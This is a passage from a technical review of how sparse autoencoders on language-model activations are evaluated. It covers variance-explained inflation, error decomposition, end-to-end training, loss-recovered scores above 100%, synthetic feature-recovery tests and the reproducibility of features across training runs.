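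The inflation varies between published SAEs mainly because their makers treat extreme tokens differently. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside PC1 was typically only 2 to 5% higher than the total FVU in the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but about twice the total FVU in Gemma Scope 2. OpenAI's SAEs scale every activation to the same length, which removes the extreme values before scoring. On the original activations, the same GPT-2 SAE's error outside PC1 was 10.9 times its total FVU. Normalising can thus fix the score without improving the reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on normalised Qwen activations, the share of variance the SAEs missed outside PC1 rose from 32% to 47%.

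*Qwen-Scope* filtered out extreme activations when training its SAEs, which show the clearest case of inflation. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, one of these SAEs explained 67% of the variance on ordinary tokens. Including the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations raised this to 77%, even though the SAE's error on those tokens was 21 times their variance outside the first principal component, with both measured outside that component. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't state the cutoff for its filter, so Delisle and Tan had to choose their own.

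The simplest remedy is to exclude the first token. This reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. But the share is still 92% in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, because other tokens have massive activations too. Even in Llama, if the text has no start-of-text token, PC1 still accounts for 91% of the variance after the first position is excluded.

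An SAE can still harm the network's predictions when it is used on tokens that were excluded from its score. GPT-2 SAEs trained without extreme activations reconstructed ordinary tokens slightly better than standard ones, but when Delisle and Tan spliced them in at every token, the loss was 5.32 instead of 4.11. Later tokens attend to the first one, so a bad reconstruction there can worsen predictions throughout the text. A tester can avoid this by keeping the original activations at the excluded tokens, but should then report that the SAE replaced only part of the network's state.

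## Which part of the error matters to the network?

Squared error gives equal weight to everything an SAE leaves out of an activation, though some of it hardly affects the network's output and some affects it a great deal. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by analysing the error, and by training SAEs to preserve the network's output instead of its activations. SAEs trained on the output can return vectors with less than a sixth of the original norm and still degrade the network's output no more than standard SAEs do.

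### How predictable is the error?

Engels and colleagues found that an SAE's errors are much easier to predict if you know the activation, which would not be true if the errors were pure noise. They took published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear formulas to 150,000 of them and tested the formulas on the rest.

One formula predicted the squared length of the error as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. It explained 70 to 95% of the variation between tokens (the paper's abstract gives "> 90%") and worked best in the middle layers. Another formula multiplied the activation by a matrix to predict the whole error vector, which is harder. The share explained ranged from 15 to 72%, which the abstract summarizes as about half, and was lower for SAEs with more features or a higher L0.

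Shrinkage doesn't account for the result. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if the matrix had only restored the missing length, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation. The cosine between the predictions and the activation was only about 0.5.

The errors also recur on the same tokens across SAEs with different numbers of features. Engels and colleagues multiplied a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant, and the result predicted a larger SAE's errors well. A researcher can therefore find many of the texts that a large SAE will reconstruct poorly by training a small one first.

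Missing features would explain why the length of the error is so predictable. Suppose an SAE lacks two features that point in perpendicular directions and always have strengths of 3 and 4 when present. The squared error is 9 when only the first is present, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are. A linear formula, 3 times the first strength plus 4 times the second, gives exactly these numbers. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the formula would be only approximate.

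### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the matrix predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". Suppose an SAE has no feature for the first number of an activation. The error in that number then equals the number itself, so the matrix can predict the error by copying the number, and the error is linear. Now suppose the SAE has a feature for the number, but the feature outputs 0 for values below 2 and copies larger ones exactly. Values of 1, 1.5 and 3 then give errors of 1, 1.5 and 0. No straight line passes through these three points, so some of this error is nonlinear.

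Gao and colleagues found that squared error levels off above zero as SAEs get wider. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, Engels and colleagues found that wider SAEs had less linear error, while nonlinear error stayed about the same as long as L0 did. In other layers, nonlinear error fell slightly. They suggest that the linear part consists mostly of features the SAE hasn't learned, along with any dense structure that a few features can't capture, and that the nonlinear part comes mostly from mistakes the SAE introduces, such as wrong strengths for features it already has.

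Three tests gave some support to this account:

- The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict from the activation, as one would expect if it contained fewer missing features.
- A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear error.
- A language model that had to predict when the new features would be active, from written descriptions of them, did about 5 percentage points better on the features from the linear error.

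The last two differences are small, given that the parts of the error are supposedly different in kind. If the nonlinear error contained no missing features, one might expect the second SAE to do much worse.

The researchers also tested the split on artificial activations. They used an SAE's own reconstructions as the activations, so that they knew every feature, and then added noise to either the activation or its reconstruction. Noise in the reconstruction showed up mainly as nonlinear error (correlation 0.90), and noise in the activation mainly as dense structure (0.98). A similar test failed on sums of random vectors, so the method depends on how the features are arranged. It gives a reasonable estimate for real SAEs, but it can't be used to count missing features.

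Engels and colleagues tested how the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each affect the network by adding one part at a time back to the reconstruction and splicing the result into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Restoring either part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore also harms the network's performance. If it really stays constant as SAEs grow, using wider dictionaries with the same L0 will not remove the loss it causes.

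The researchers also tried to reduce the nonlinear error by keeping each SAE's decoder but replacing its encoder with a slower search for the active features in each activation. This lowered total FVU by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. They had more success predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network, which explained 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error in the SAE they tested.

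### Training on the output

The linear and nonlinear parts are defined by how well the activation predicts them, which says nothing about how the network uses them. A more direct approach is to let the network's output decide what the SAE keeps. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that squared error is the wrong target, because an SAE can spend much of its limited capacity on patterns in the text that matter little to the network's predictions. They trained three kinds of SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, all with an L1 penalty:

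- A local SAE minimises the squared error of the activation, as usual.
- An end-to-end SAE minimises the KL divergence between the normal and the spliced network's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed, and nothing in the loss rewards a reconstruction for resembling the activation.
- An end-to-end SAE with a downstream term also minimises the squared differences between the normal and the spliced network's activations at all later layers.

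The downstream term addresses a risk in the plain end-to-end method, where the SAE could learn to produce the right output by sending later layers a signal they don't normally receive.

The table compares SAEs from Braun and colleagues, who chose ones that raised the loss by similar amounts within each layer. Without an SAE, the network's loss was 3.139. The last column gives the average ratio of the reconstruction's length to the original's, excluding the first token of each text.

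| Layer (from 0) | SAE | L0 | Increase in loss | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | local | 73.5 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| 2 | end-to-end | 33.4 | 0.020 | 0.67 |
| 2 | end-to-end + downstream | 36.2 | 0.015 | 0.74 |
| 6 | local | 69.4 | 0.144 | 0.92 |
| 6 | end-to-end | 27.5 | 0.145 | 0.31 |
| 6 | end-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 0.124 | 0.56 |
| 10 | local | 162.7 | 0.122 | 0.91 |
| 10 | end-to-end | 62.3 | 0.131 | 0.15 |
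| 10 | end-to-end + downstream | 70.2 | 0.144 | 0.32 |

Both end-to-end methods needed at most about half as many active features as the local method for a similar increase in loss. At layer 6 they also used fewer features over the whole dataset, 22,000 and 15,000 compared with 26,000 for the local method. When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with the same L0 at that layer, the end-to-end ones raised the loss less than 45% as much as the local ones. The local SAEs still did worse when given more training text or a larger dictionary. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

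In automated tests, features from the downstream version were at least as easy to interpret as local ones. So by this measure, the gain in efficiency didn't come from features that are harder to interpret.

### What does a length ratio of 0.15 show?

At layer 10, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions had 15% of the original vectors' length and the local SAE's had 91%, yet the two did about as much damage to the network. For SAEs in the residual stream, the length ratio is therefore a poor test of how well the network will work with the reconstructions spliced in.

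The vectors get so short because the training loss no longer directly opposes the L1 penalty. In a local SAE, lost length increases the squared error. An end-to-end SAE's training loss increases only if the network's output changes, and normalisation cancels most of the effect of length on the next layer's input. Shrinking every feature therefore reduces the penalty with little effect on the training loss.

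Shortening the vector does some harm, as Braun and colleagues point out, because later updates become too large relative to the stream. The update that turned the stream by 11.3° in the earlier example would turn it by 53° if the vector shrank from length 10 to 1.5. But only two of GPT-2 small's twelve layers run after the SAE at layer 10. The SAE also learned its features while those two layers were receiving its short vectors, so it could adapt to the changed proportions. A standard SAE couldn't adapt in this way if someone shortened its output to 15% after training.

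Preserving the norm would mean multiplying these reconstructions by nearly 7 on average. This would correct the proportions, but it would also give the later layers a different balance from the one the SAE was trained with. Braun and colleagues normalised the vectors only to compare them with the originals. That greatly increased the variance explained by the end-to-end SAEs, though the overall pattern stayed similar. The end-to-end SAEs also got the directions wrong, and did significantly worse on them than the local SAEs.

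An SAE's errors can therefore be large in both length and direction but have little effect on the network's output, if training has steered them towards changes that matter little to it. Gurnee's experiment found that direction accounts for nearly all the damage from splicing in a standard SAE. That result applies to the errors standard SAEs make, and doesn't imply that every error in direction is harmful.

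The plain end-to-end SAE also moved activations in later layers much further from their normal values than the local SAE did, even though the predictions were about equally good. The spliced network might have been computing the same output in a different way. The features also varied a lot with the random starting point, which suggests that many different dictionaries can satisfy the same objective. Adding the downstream term largely solved both problems. Errors in later layers became very similar to the local SAE's, and separate training runs found similar features.

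### A direction that the network hardly uses

In GPT-2, a local SAE can waste capacity on the first principal component (PC1) of the activations before layer 10, which points almost exactly along the massive activation at the first token. Braun and colleagues found that, for the SAE with the downstream term, the correlation between original and reconstructed values along PC1 was 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at all others.

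To test whether this mattered, they replaced the value along PC1 at every token except the first with a value from another text. The KL divergence from the normal predictions was only 0.01, lower than for any other of the first 30 principal components. The exact value at these tokens therefore has little effect on the output, which fits Delisle and Tan's finding that GPT-2's PC1 contains almost no information beyond position.

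The local SAE still reproduced the direction accurately, because doing so lowers its squared error. In a map of the two dictionaries, a region of features pointing partly away from PC1 contained 593 features from the local SAE and 2 from the other. Those 593 features mostly help to reproduce a number the network ignores, though few people would guess this from reading them.

However, the test covers only ordinary web text. A value that hardly affects average predictions there could still matter in rare cases, and training an SAE on average KL divergence does little to preserve it.

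### Pruned neurons against transcoders

A comparison on newer models shows the same split between activation scores and output scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, offers that the layer's own neurons don't. They made the neurons sparse without training a dictionary:

1. Run the MLP layer as usual and compute the activity of all its neurons.
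2. Keep only the k most active neurons, where k is around 50, and set the rest to zero.
3. Pass these through the layer's original output weights.

This did badly on Gemma 3 4B. The KL divergence was high, and the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. One likely reason is that Gemma 3 normalises each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The normalisation would remove an error in the output's length before it affected the rest of the network, but the FVU still includes that error.

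Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a correction matrix that multiplies the pruned layer's output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although their FVU was still much higher. The two replacements therefore ranked in opposite orders on output error, measured by KL divergence, and activation error, measured by FVU.

Two further terms, a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output and a learned vector added by each active neuron, reduced the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. In the comparison across models, the direct path was enough to bring the neurons' FVU below the transcoders' as well. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

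That is plausible, but the comparison favours the neurons in one respect. The corrections were trained on a mixture of FVU and KL divergence, and transcoders aren't usually trained on KL divergence. Some of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from the training loss, as it did for end-to-end SAEs. A fairer test would fine-tune the transcoders on the same mixture, as Gemma Scope 2 did with a few SAEs. The correction also needs explaining. For Gemma 3 4B, its matrix has about 6.6 million weights per layer, and every active neuron's contribution passes through them.

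This objection applies less to the finding that FVU can fall without any change in KL divergence, because the neuron replacements being compared all had the same kind of training. An improved activation score can come entirely from a part of the output that the rest of the network barely uses.

Many of the transcoders' features were close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 8.9% of the dictionary's features were neuron features, but they accounted for 63.8% of all feature activity.

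The neuron features also seem to be the part of the transcoder that responds as the original layer does. The researchers compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer, which describe how small changes in the input affect the output. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for its other features. Those features could still matter under larger changes, which a Jacobian doesn't describe.

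### Equal scores can keep different information

Suppose an activation is (3, 3, 6), where the first number indicates whether a text is in French and the second whether it contains computer code. One SAE reconstructs it as (0, 3, 6) and another as (3, 0, 6). Both use two features, and their reconstructions have the same squared error, 9, and the same length. But the first SAE has lost the information that the text is in French, and the second has lost the information that it contains code. If this happens on every such text, someone who needs to detect French can use only the second SAE, even though both get the same score on any measure based on error, sparsity or length.

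Splicing may not reveal the difference either, because if the remaining layers use both numbers equally, the two SAEs may damage the predictions by the same amount on average. A researcher who wants to read a particular kind of information from a reconstruction therefore has to test for it directly, for example by training a classifier on the original activations and checking how well it works on the reconstructions.

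Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons and transcoders gives a real example of how information can differ in form. They looked for features that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". On Gemma 3 4B, they picked the feature that best detected each phrase and checked whether the text on which it was most active contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder and in almost none for the neurons.

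Yet classifiers built on the neurons could detect the phrases, with a mean score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The neurons therefore carried the information, although no single neuron represented it recognisably. On 113 other classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment and toxicity, the best single neuron did at least as well as the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested. Which replacement is more readable depends on what information one wants to read, so it can't be judged from the neurons' lower KL divergence alone.

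### Scores above 100 per cent

Loss recovered can exceed 100%, so it can't be a share of the network's function. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 103%. Splicing its SAE into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features per token, lowered the loss on web text by 0.20, an effect the paper calls "reconstruction-better-than-original". A TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised the loss by 0.10.

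Their SAE doesn't work at one fixed layer. For each token, the method chooses one of nine layers as follows:

1. Run the normal network on the text.
2. At each layer, calculate the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise that probability fastest.
3. Multiply the gradient by the activation, entry by entry, and add up the results. This estimates how much the prediction would suffer if the activation were zero.
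4. Choose the layer with the highest score, and replace only that activation with its reconstruction.

Access to the correct token does not explain why the score exceeds 100%. The method uses that token to choose the layer, but when Zeng and colleagues used the network's own most likely token instead, the loss still fell, by 0.206. Choosing layers in the same way but using separate SAEs trained at fixed layers did not reproduce the effect.

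The method still uses information that isn't in the features. It has to run the whole network forwards and backwards to determine where to splice. Like Gao and colleagues' SAEs, it also takes each reconstruction's mean and scale from the original activation.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the SAE removes. They split each error into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, then added the parts back to the reconstruction one at a time.

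| Spliced activation | Loss |
|---|---|
| reconstruction | 3.778 |
| reconstruction + error along the gradient | 3.667 |
| reconstruction + error at right angles | 4.108 |

Adding both parts of the error would restore the original activation, which gives a loss of about 3.98. The network thus predicted this text better without the part at right angles to the gradient, and the loss rose steadily as the researchers restored more of that part. The result held when they expanded the gradient direction to a space of up to four dimensions.

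Two other measurements are weaker evidence because they don't include the sign. The reconstruction was more closely aligned with the gradient than the original activation was, and its component along the gradient was typically 28% longer, but that component could point towards the right token or away from it. Adding back the error along the gradient lowered the loss, so the SAE must have lost something useful in that direction.

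The removed part is "prediction-orthogonal" only in the sense that a very small change in that direction would leave the next token's probability almost unchanged. The whole part is not a small change, and restoring it raised the loss by 0.33, so the network clearly responds to it. A faithful account of the network would have to explain that response, even if the response makes its predictions worse.

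A lower loss doesn't mean a better explanation. Suppose the original network gives the correct token a probability of 20%, and the spliced network gives it 30%. The loss falls from 1.61 to 1.20. If ablation would have raised it to 11.61, the loss recovered is 104%. But the spliced network can't show why the original gave only 20%, because the splice has removed or changed whatever held the probability down. The formula counts this departure from the original network's function as an extra 4% of recovery.

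The KL divergence between the original and spliced networks' predictions was 495 for ScopeSAE, 109 for the TopK SAE and 83 for another method that chooses between layers. (The scale is unusual. If these are sums over 512-token sequences, 495 is about 0.97 per token.) ScopeSAE also had nearly twice the TopK SAE's reconstruction error, 0.24 against 0.13. Zeng and colleagues argue that both results are expected consequences of sharper predictions and don't indicate a worse reconstruction. Even if they are right, the network behaves less like the original with ScopeSAE spliced in than with the TopK SAE.

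They also fine-tuned the decoder on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence, leaving the encoder unchanged. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, and the loss, which had been below the original network's, rose to 0.07 above it. They take this as evidence that the improvement depended on directions the decoder had learned from prediction-relevant activations. But successfully matching the original network's predictions would bring the loss back towards the original's, whatever had lowered it. The experiment shows more clearly that the score can mislead, because loss recovered fell from 103% to 99%. By that measure fine-tuning made the SAE worse, even though the spliced network's predictions had become about five times closer to the original's.

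## Can a good reconstruction be built from the wrong features?

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with features that differ from the ones the network uses. This is hard to check on a real network because nobody knows its true features. Researchers have therefore tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, frozen parts of SAEs at random values, trained SAEs on untrained networks, and compared the features from repeated training runs.

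### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a network represents French with the direction (1, 0) and legal language with (0, 1), and that the two always occur together in the training texts. Each activation in the table is a sum of these two directions, but it is also a sum of two blended directions, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Activation | Strengths on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Strengths on (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) |
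|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 7 and 7 | 5 and 5 |
| (10, 11) | 10 and 11 | 5 and 10 |
| (11, 10) | 11 and 10 | 10 and 5 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly with two active features, so they have the same L0 and the same score on every measure of reconstruction. But they lead to different conclusions about the network. Removing the French direction from (10, 11) leaves (0, 11), while removing the blended feature closest to French leaves (6, 8), which still contains 6 of the original 10 units of French.

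Training a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 doesn't favour either dictionary. An L1 penalty favours the blended one, because its strengths for (7, 7) add up to 10 instead of 14. The training data could rule out the blended dictionary only if French sometimes appeared without legal language. An activation of (5, 0) from such text would need a strength of −10.7 on one of the blended directions, and an SAE's strengths can't be negative.

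Sparsity can favour the wrong features even when concepts do occur separately. Karvonen and colleagues include a test for one such case, feature absorption. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for "snake", so that the word "snake" gives (1, 1). An SAE with the correct features needs both of them to reconstruct (1, 1). If it tilts its "snake" feature to (0.71, 0.71), it can use that feature alone and leave "starts with S" off. The reconstruction is just as good and uses fewer active features, but the "starts with S" feature now has an exception that its label doesn't suggest.

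### Looking for features that researchers put in

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find the right dictionary when someone knows what it is:

1. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions to serve as the true features.
2. For each artificial activation, they switched on about 20 of these features at random, gave each a random strength, and added them up.
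3. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so both numbers matched the truth.
4. For each true feature, they calculated its cosine with the most similar feature in the SAE.

The comparison covered TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of activations, so the number can vary between activations. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of features, and each group must reconstruct the activation on its own.

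When all the true features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on every activation.

They then varied how often each feature was active, from about one activation in 16 for the most common to about one in 300,000 for the rarest. All four SAE designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

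The SAEs found almost only the most frequent features. With these feature frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features.

### Are the artificial data realistic?

No one appears to have published a direct reply to this experiment. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) criticise synthetic tests of SAEs in general as too small and unrealistic, and offer a larger one, *SynthSAEBench*. Its artificial activations have 768 dimensions and 16,384 true features, some of which tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, so that a "golden retriever" feature can be active only when "dog" is. The features also overlap less, with an average cosine similarity of 0.15 between each feature and its closest neighbour, compared with roughly 0.35 for 3,200 random directions in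 100 dimensions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the true number, because they expect the same to be true of SAEs trained on real language models. No design recovered the features perfectly. The matching pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time to fit whatever is still missing from the reconstruction, explained the most variance, but its features were poor. When the researchers increased the overlap between true features, it explained more variance while its features got worse. Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite poor reconstruction, so choosing between these two designs by reconstruction would have favored the one with worse features.

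The information needed to detect the true features was available, since classifiers trained with the correct labels detected them with an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity between true and learned features of 0.64 at 20 active features and 0.83 at 100. The other designs explained 77 to 89% of the variance, but their average cosines were 0.31 to 0.50. Matryoshka had the lowest average cosine, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best design. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, so their results don't settle which design recovers features best, but both found that explained variance is a poor guide to this.

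Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, which is doubtful because their own data are unusually crowded. Both tests assume that every feature is a straight direction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate. The 7 to 9% therefore can't be taken as an estimate for real SAEs, but it does show that an SAE can reconstruct well with few active features without having found the true ones.

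### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn only in part:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions that determine what each feature responds to stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

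The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Concept detection is how accurately the best single feature recognises things like sentiment or programming language, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes the features of a word such as "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives French as its language.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
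|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated descriptions fitted the soft-frozen features almost as well as the fully trained ones (scores of 0.88 versus 0.90). When Korznikov and colleagues spliced the SAEs into the network, the soft-frozen version did about as well as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and sometimes better. The other two versions did modestly worse than fully trained SAEs.

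The paper overstates its result when it says that its baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. It quotes the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline did well on every test. Across designs, layers and models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at concept detection in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30.

The soft-frozen directions are also only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction the SAE needs, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an SAE has practically no chance of matching a given feature within this constraint, but a partial match may be enough for these tests. When they raised the required cosine to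 0.95, variance explained fell to 69.1%, concept detection only to 0.637 and editing to 0.681. Even then, a direction could still have a cosine of about 0.31 with a useful one.

The frozen encoder is a cleaner test of concept detection because, apart from the threshold, what its features respond to is random. It keeps 62% of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. An accuracy of 0.72 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that a random encoder gets 0.64. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and judging the gap between the design and the baselines separately on each test.

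### SAEs on a network that has learned nothing

One can also randomise the network and leave the SAE alone. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, later presented at ICLR 2026, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five variants of each model:

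| Variant | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| trained | nothing |
| re-randomised | replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix |
| re-randomised except embeddings | did the same, but kept the weights that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions |
| step 0 | used the published weights from before training began |
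| control | kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then used it to identify which marked tokens activated the feature. The scores for the randomised networks were often close to those for the trained one, especially in the larger models, while the control was near chance. Explained variance and cosine similarity also separated the control from the rest better than they separated trained from random networks. Loss recovered was uninformative here because a random network's loss is very poor with or without the SAE.

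A measure of how many different tokens activate a feature was better at distinguishing trained networks from randomised ones. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary because responding to many tokens doesn't by itself make a feature abstract.

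An SAE that scores well on a random network may still have found real features. Words are sparse, because any one of them is absent from most positions in a text. If an activation is a sum of a few word directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, which an SAE can still find. A feature for the word "cat" may then be real and easy to describe, but it comes from the text, and the network did not have to learn it. Heap and colleagues' result shows that average description scores and reconstruction can't establish that an SAE has found something the network learned. They don't claim that SAEs on trained models find only features like this.

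### Do different training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with different random starting points often learn different features, so the data and the training objective don't determine a single dictionary. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Delisle and Tan showed that massive activations can cause some of this instability, but Paulo and Belrose saw disagreement across several layers, three language models and two datasets.

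Dictionaries from different runs also come to agree much later in training than they reach good reconstruction. Liu studied this in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic (*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, ICML 2026). Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the similarity between TopK dictionaries from different runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

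This similarity is the average cosine between each feature and its closest match in the other dictionary. It is above zero even for unrelated dictionaries, because among thousands of random directions some will be fairly close by chance. In Liu's experiment, random dictionaries would have scored about 0.30. Another ICML paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

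Korznikov and colleagues saw something similar within a single training run. After 5% of training, their SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starting values. Small adjustments to many random directions can apparently be enough to explain most of the variance.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and matched each SAE's features one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet loss recovered was only modestly below the 500-million-token score after 5 million tokens, and generally very close to it after 25 million. The features were therefore still changing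 after the reconstruction score had levelled off.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove when more data should lead separate training runs to the same dictionary. The runs must share an objective, have enough data to estimate it, and come close to its optimum. The objective must also have only one best dictionary, apart from the order of the features. In the French and legal example, this last condition fails for a TopK SAE, so no amount of similar text would help the runs agree.

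Runs can agree with each other and still have the wrong features. In that example, an L1 penalty would push every run towards the same blended directions. Liu also found that restarting inactive features raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, after which it fell below its level without restarts. Runs can also disagree when their features are correct. If a network has far more features than the SAE has room for, two runs might each learn a different selection of true ones. But a researcher who claims that one feature from one run is part of the network needs more evidence than that run can provide.

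### Is a dictionary useful if it isn't unique?

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the network uses. For example, a feature that reliably detects toxic text can be used to filter it, even if another training run would divide the same information differently.

Different dictionaries may also agree about groups of features. In the French and legal example, both pairs of directions span the same plane, so removing both features of either pair from (10, 11) leaves (0, 0). Removing only one gives different results. There is some evidence that real SAEs behave like this. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and others found that SAE features span similar spaces even in different language models. Gerasimov and others found that features which vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction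 or prediction. These features fall into small groups that span the same subspaces each time.

This defence works for some claims about groups of features, but researchers mostly label, monitor and change features one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues make this objection, and add that even when a classifier could use five features at once, fully trained SAEs beat the best frozen version by only 2.6 to 7.1 percentage points in accuracy. However, five features chosen from 73,728 are a narrow test of whether a whole dictionary captures the right subspaces.

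How much it matters whether a dictionary is unique depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Someone who builds a filter from its features only has to show that the filter works on new text. But if they claim that the network computes its answer from a particular feature, that feature has to exist in the network, and a different dictionary with the same reconstruction score casts doubt on whether it does.

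### Tests that could supplement reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they thought researchers relied too much on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction to judge SAEs. In its tests, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on that trade-off but scored best on concept detection, absorption, editing and two tests of whether an SAE keeps separate concepts apart.

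The supplementary tests also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, which he had helped to write. He repeated the tests on the same SAE with new random seeds, compared scores with ground truth on synthetic SAEs, and checked whether the tests could distinguish different stages of training. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the two tests of whether an SAE separates concepts, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using either. The other tests were noisier and less discriminating than researchers had assumed.

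In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, features became much more reproducible with more data, but their scores on a test of feature quality mostly did not improve.

| SAEBench test | What it measures | What happened with 1 to 10% of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| sparse probing | whether one or a few features detect a labelled concept | scores close to the full-data SAE, sometimes higher |
| feature absorption | whether a concept's main feature fails where others take over | often better than with full data |
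| automated interpretability | whether a written description predicts when a feature is active | no steady trend |
| RAVEL | whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related ones alone | no steady trend |
| unlearning | whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject only | large variation between SAEs |
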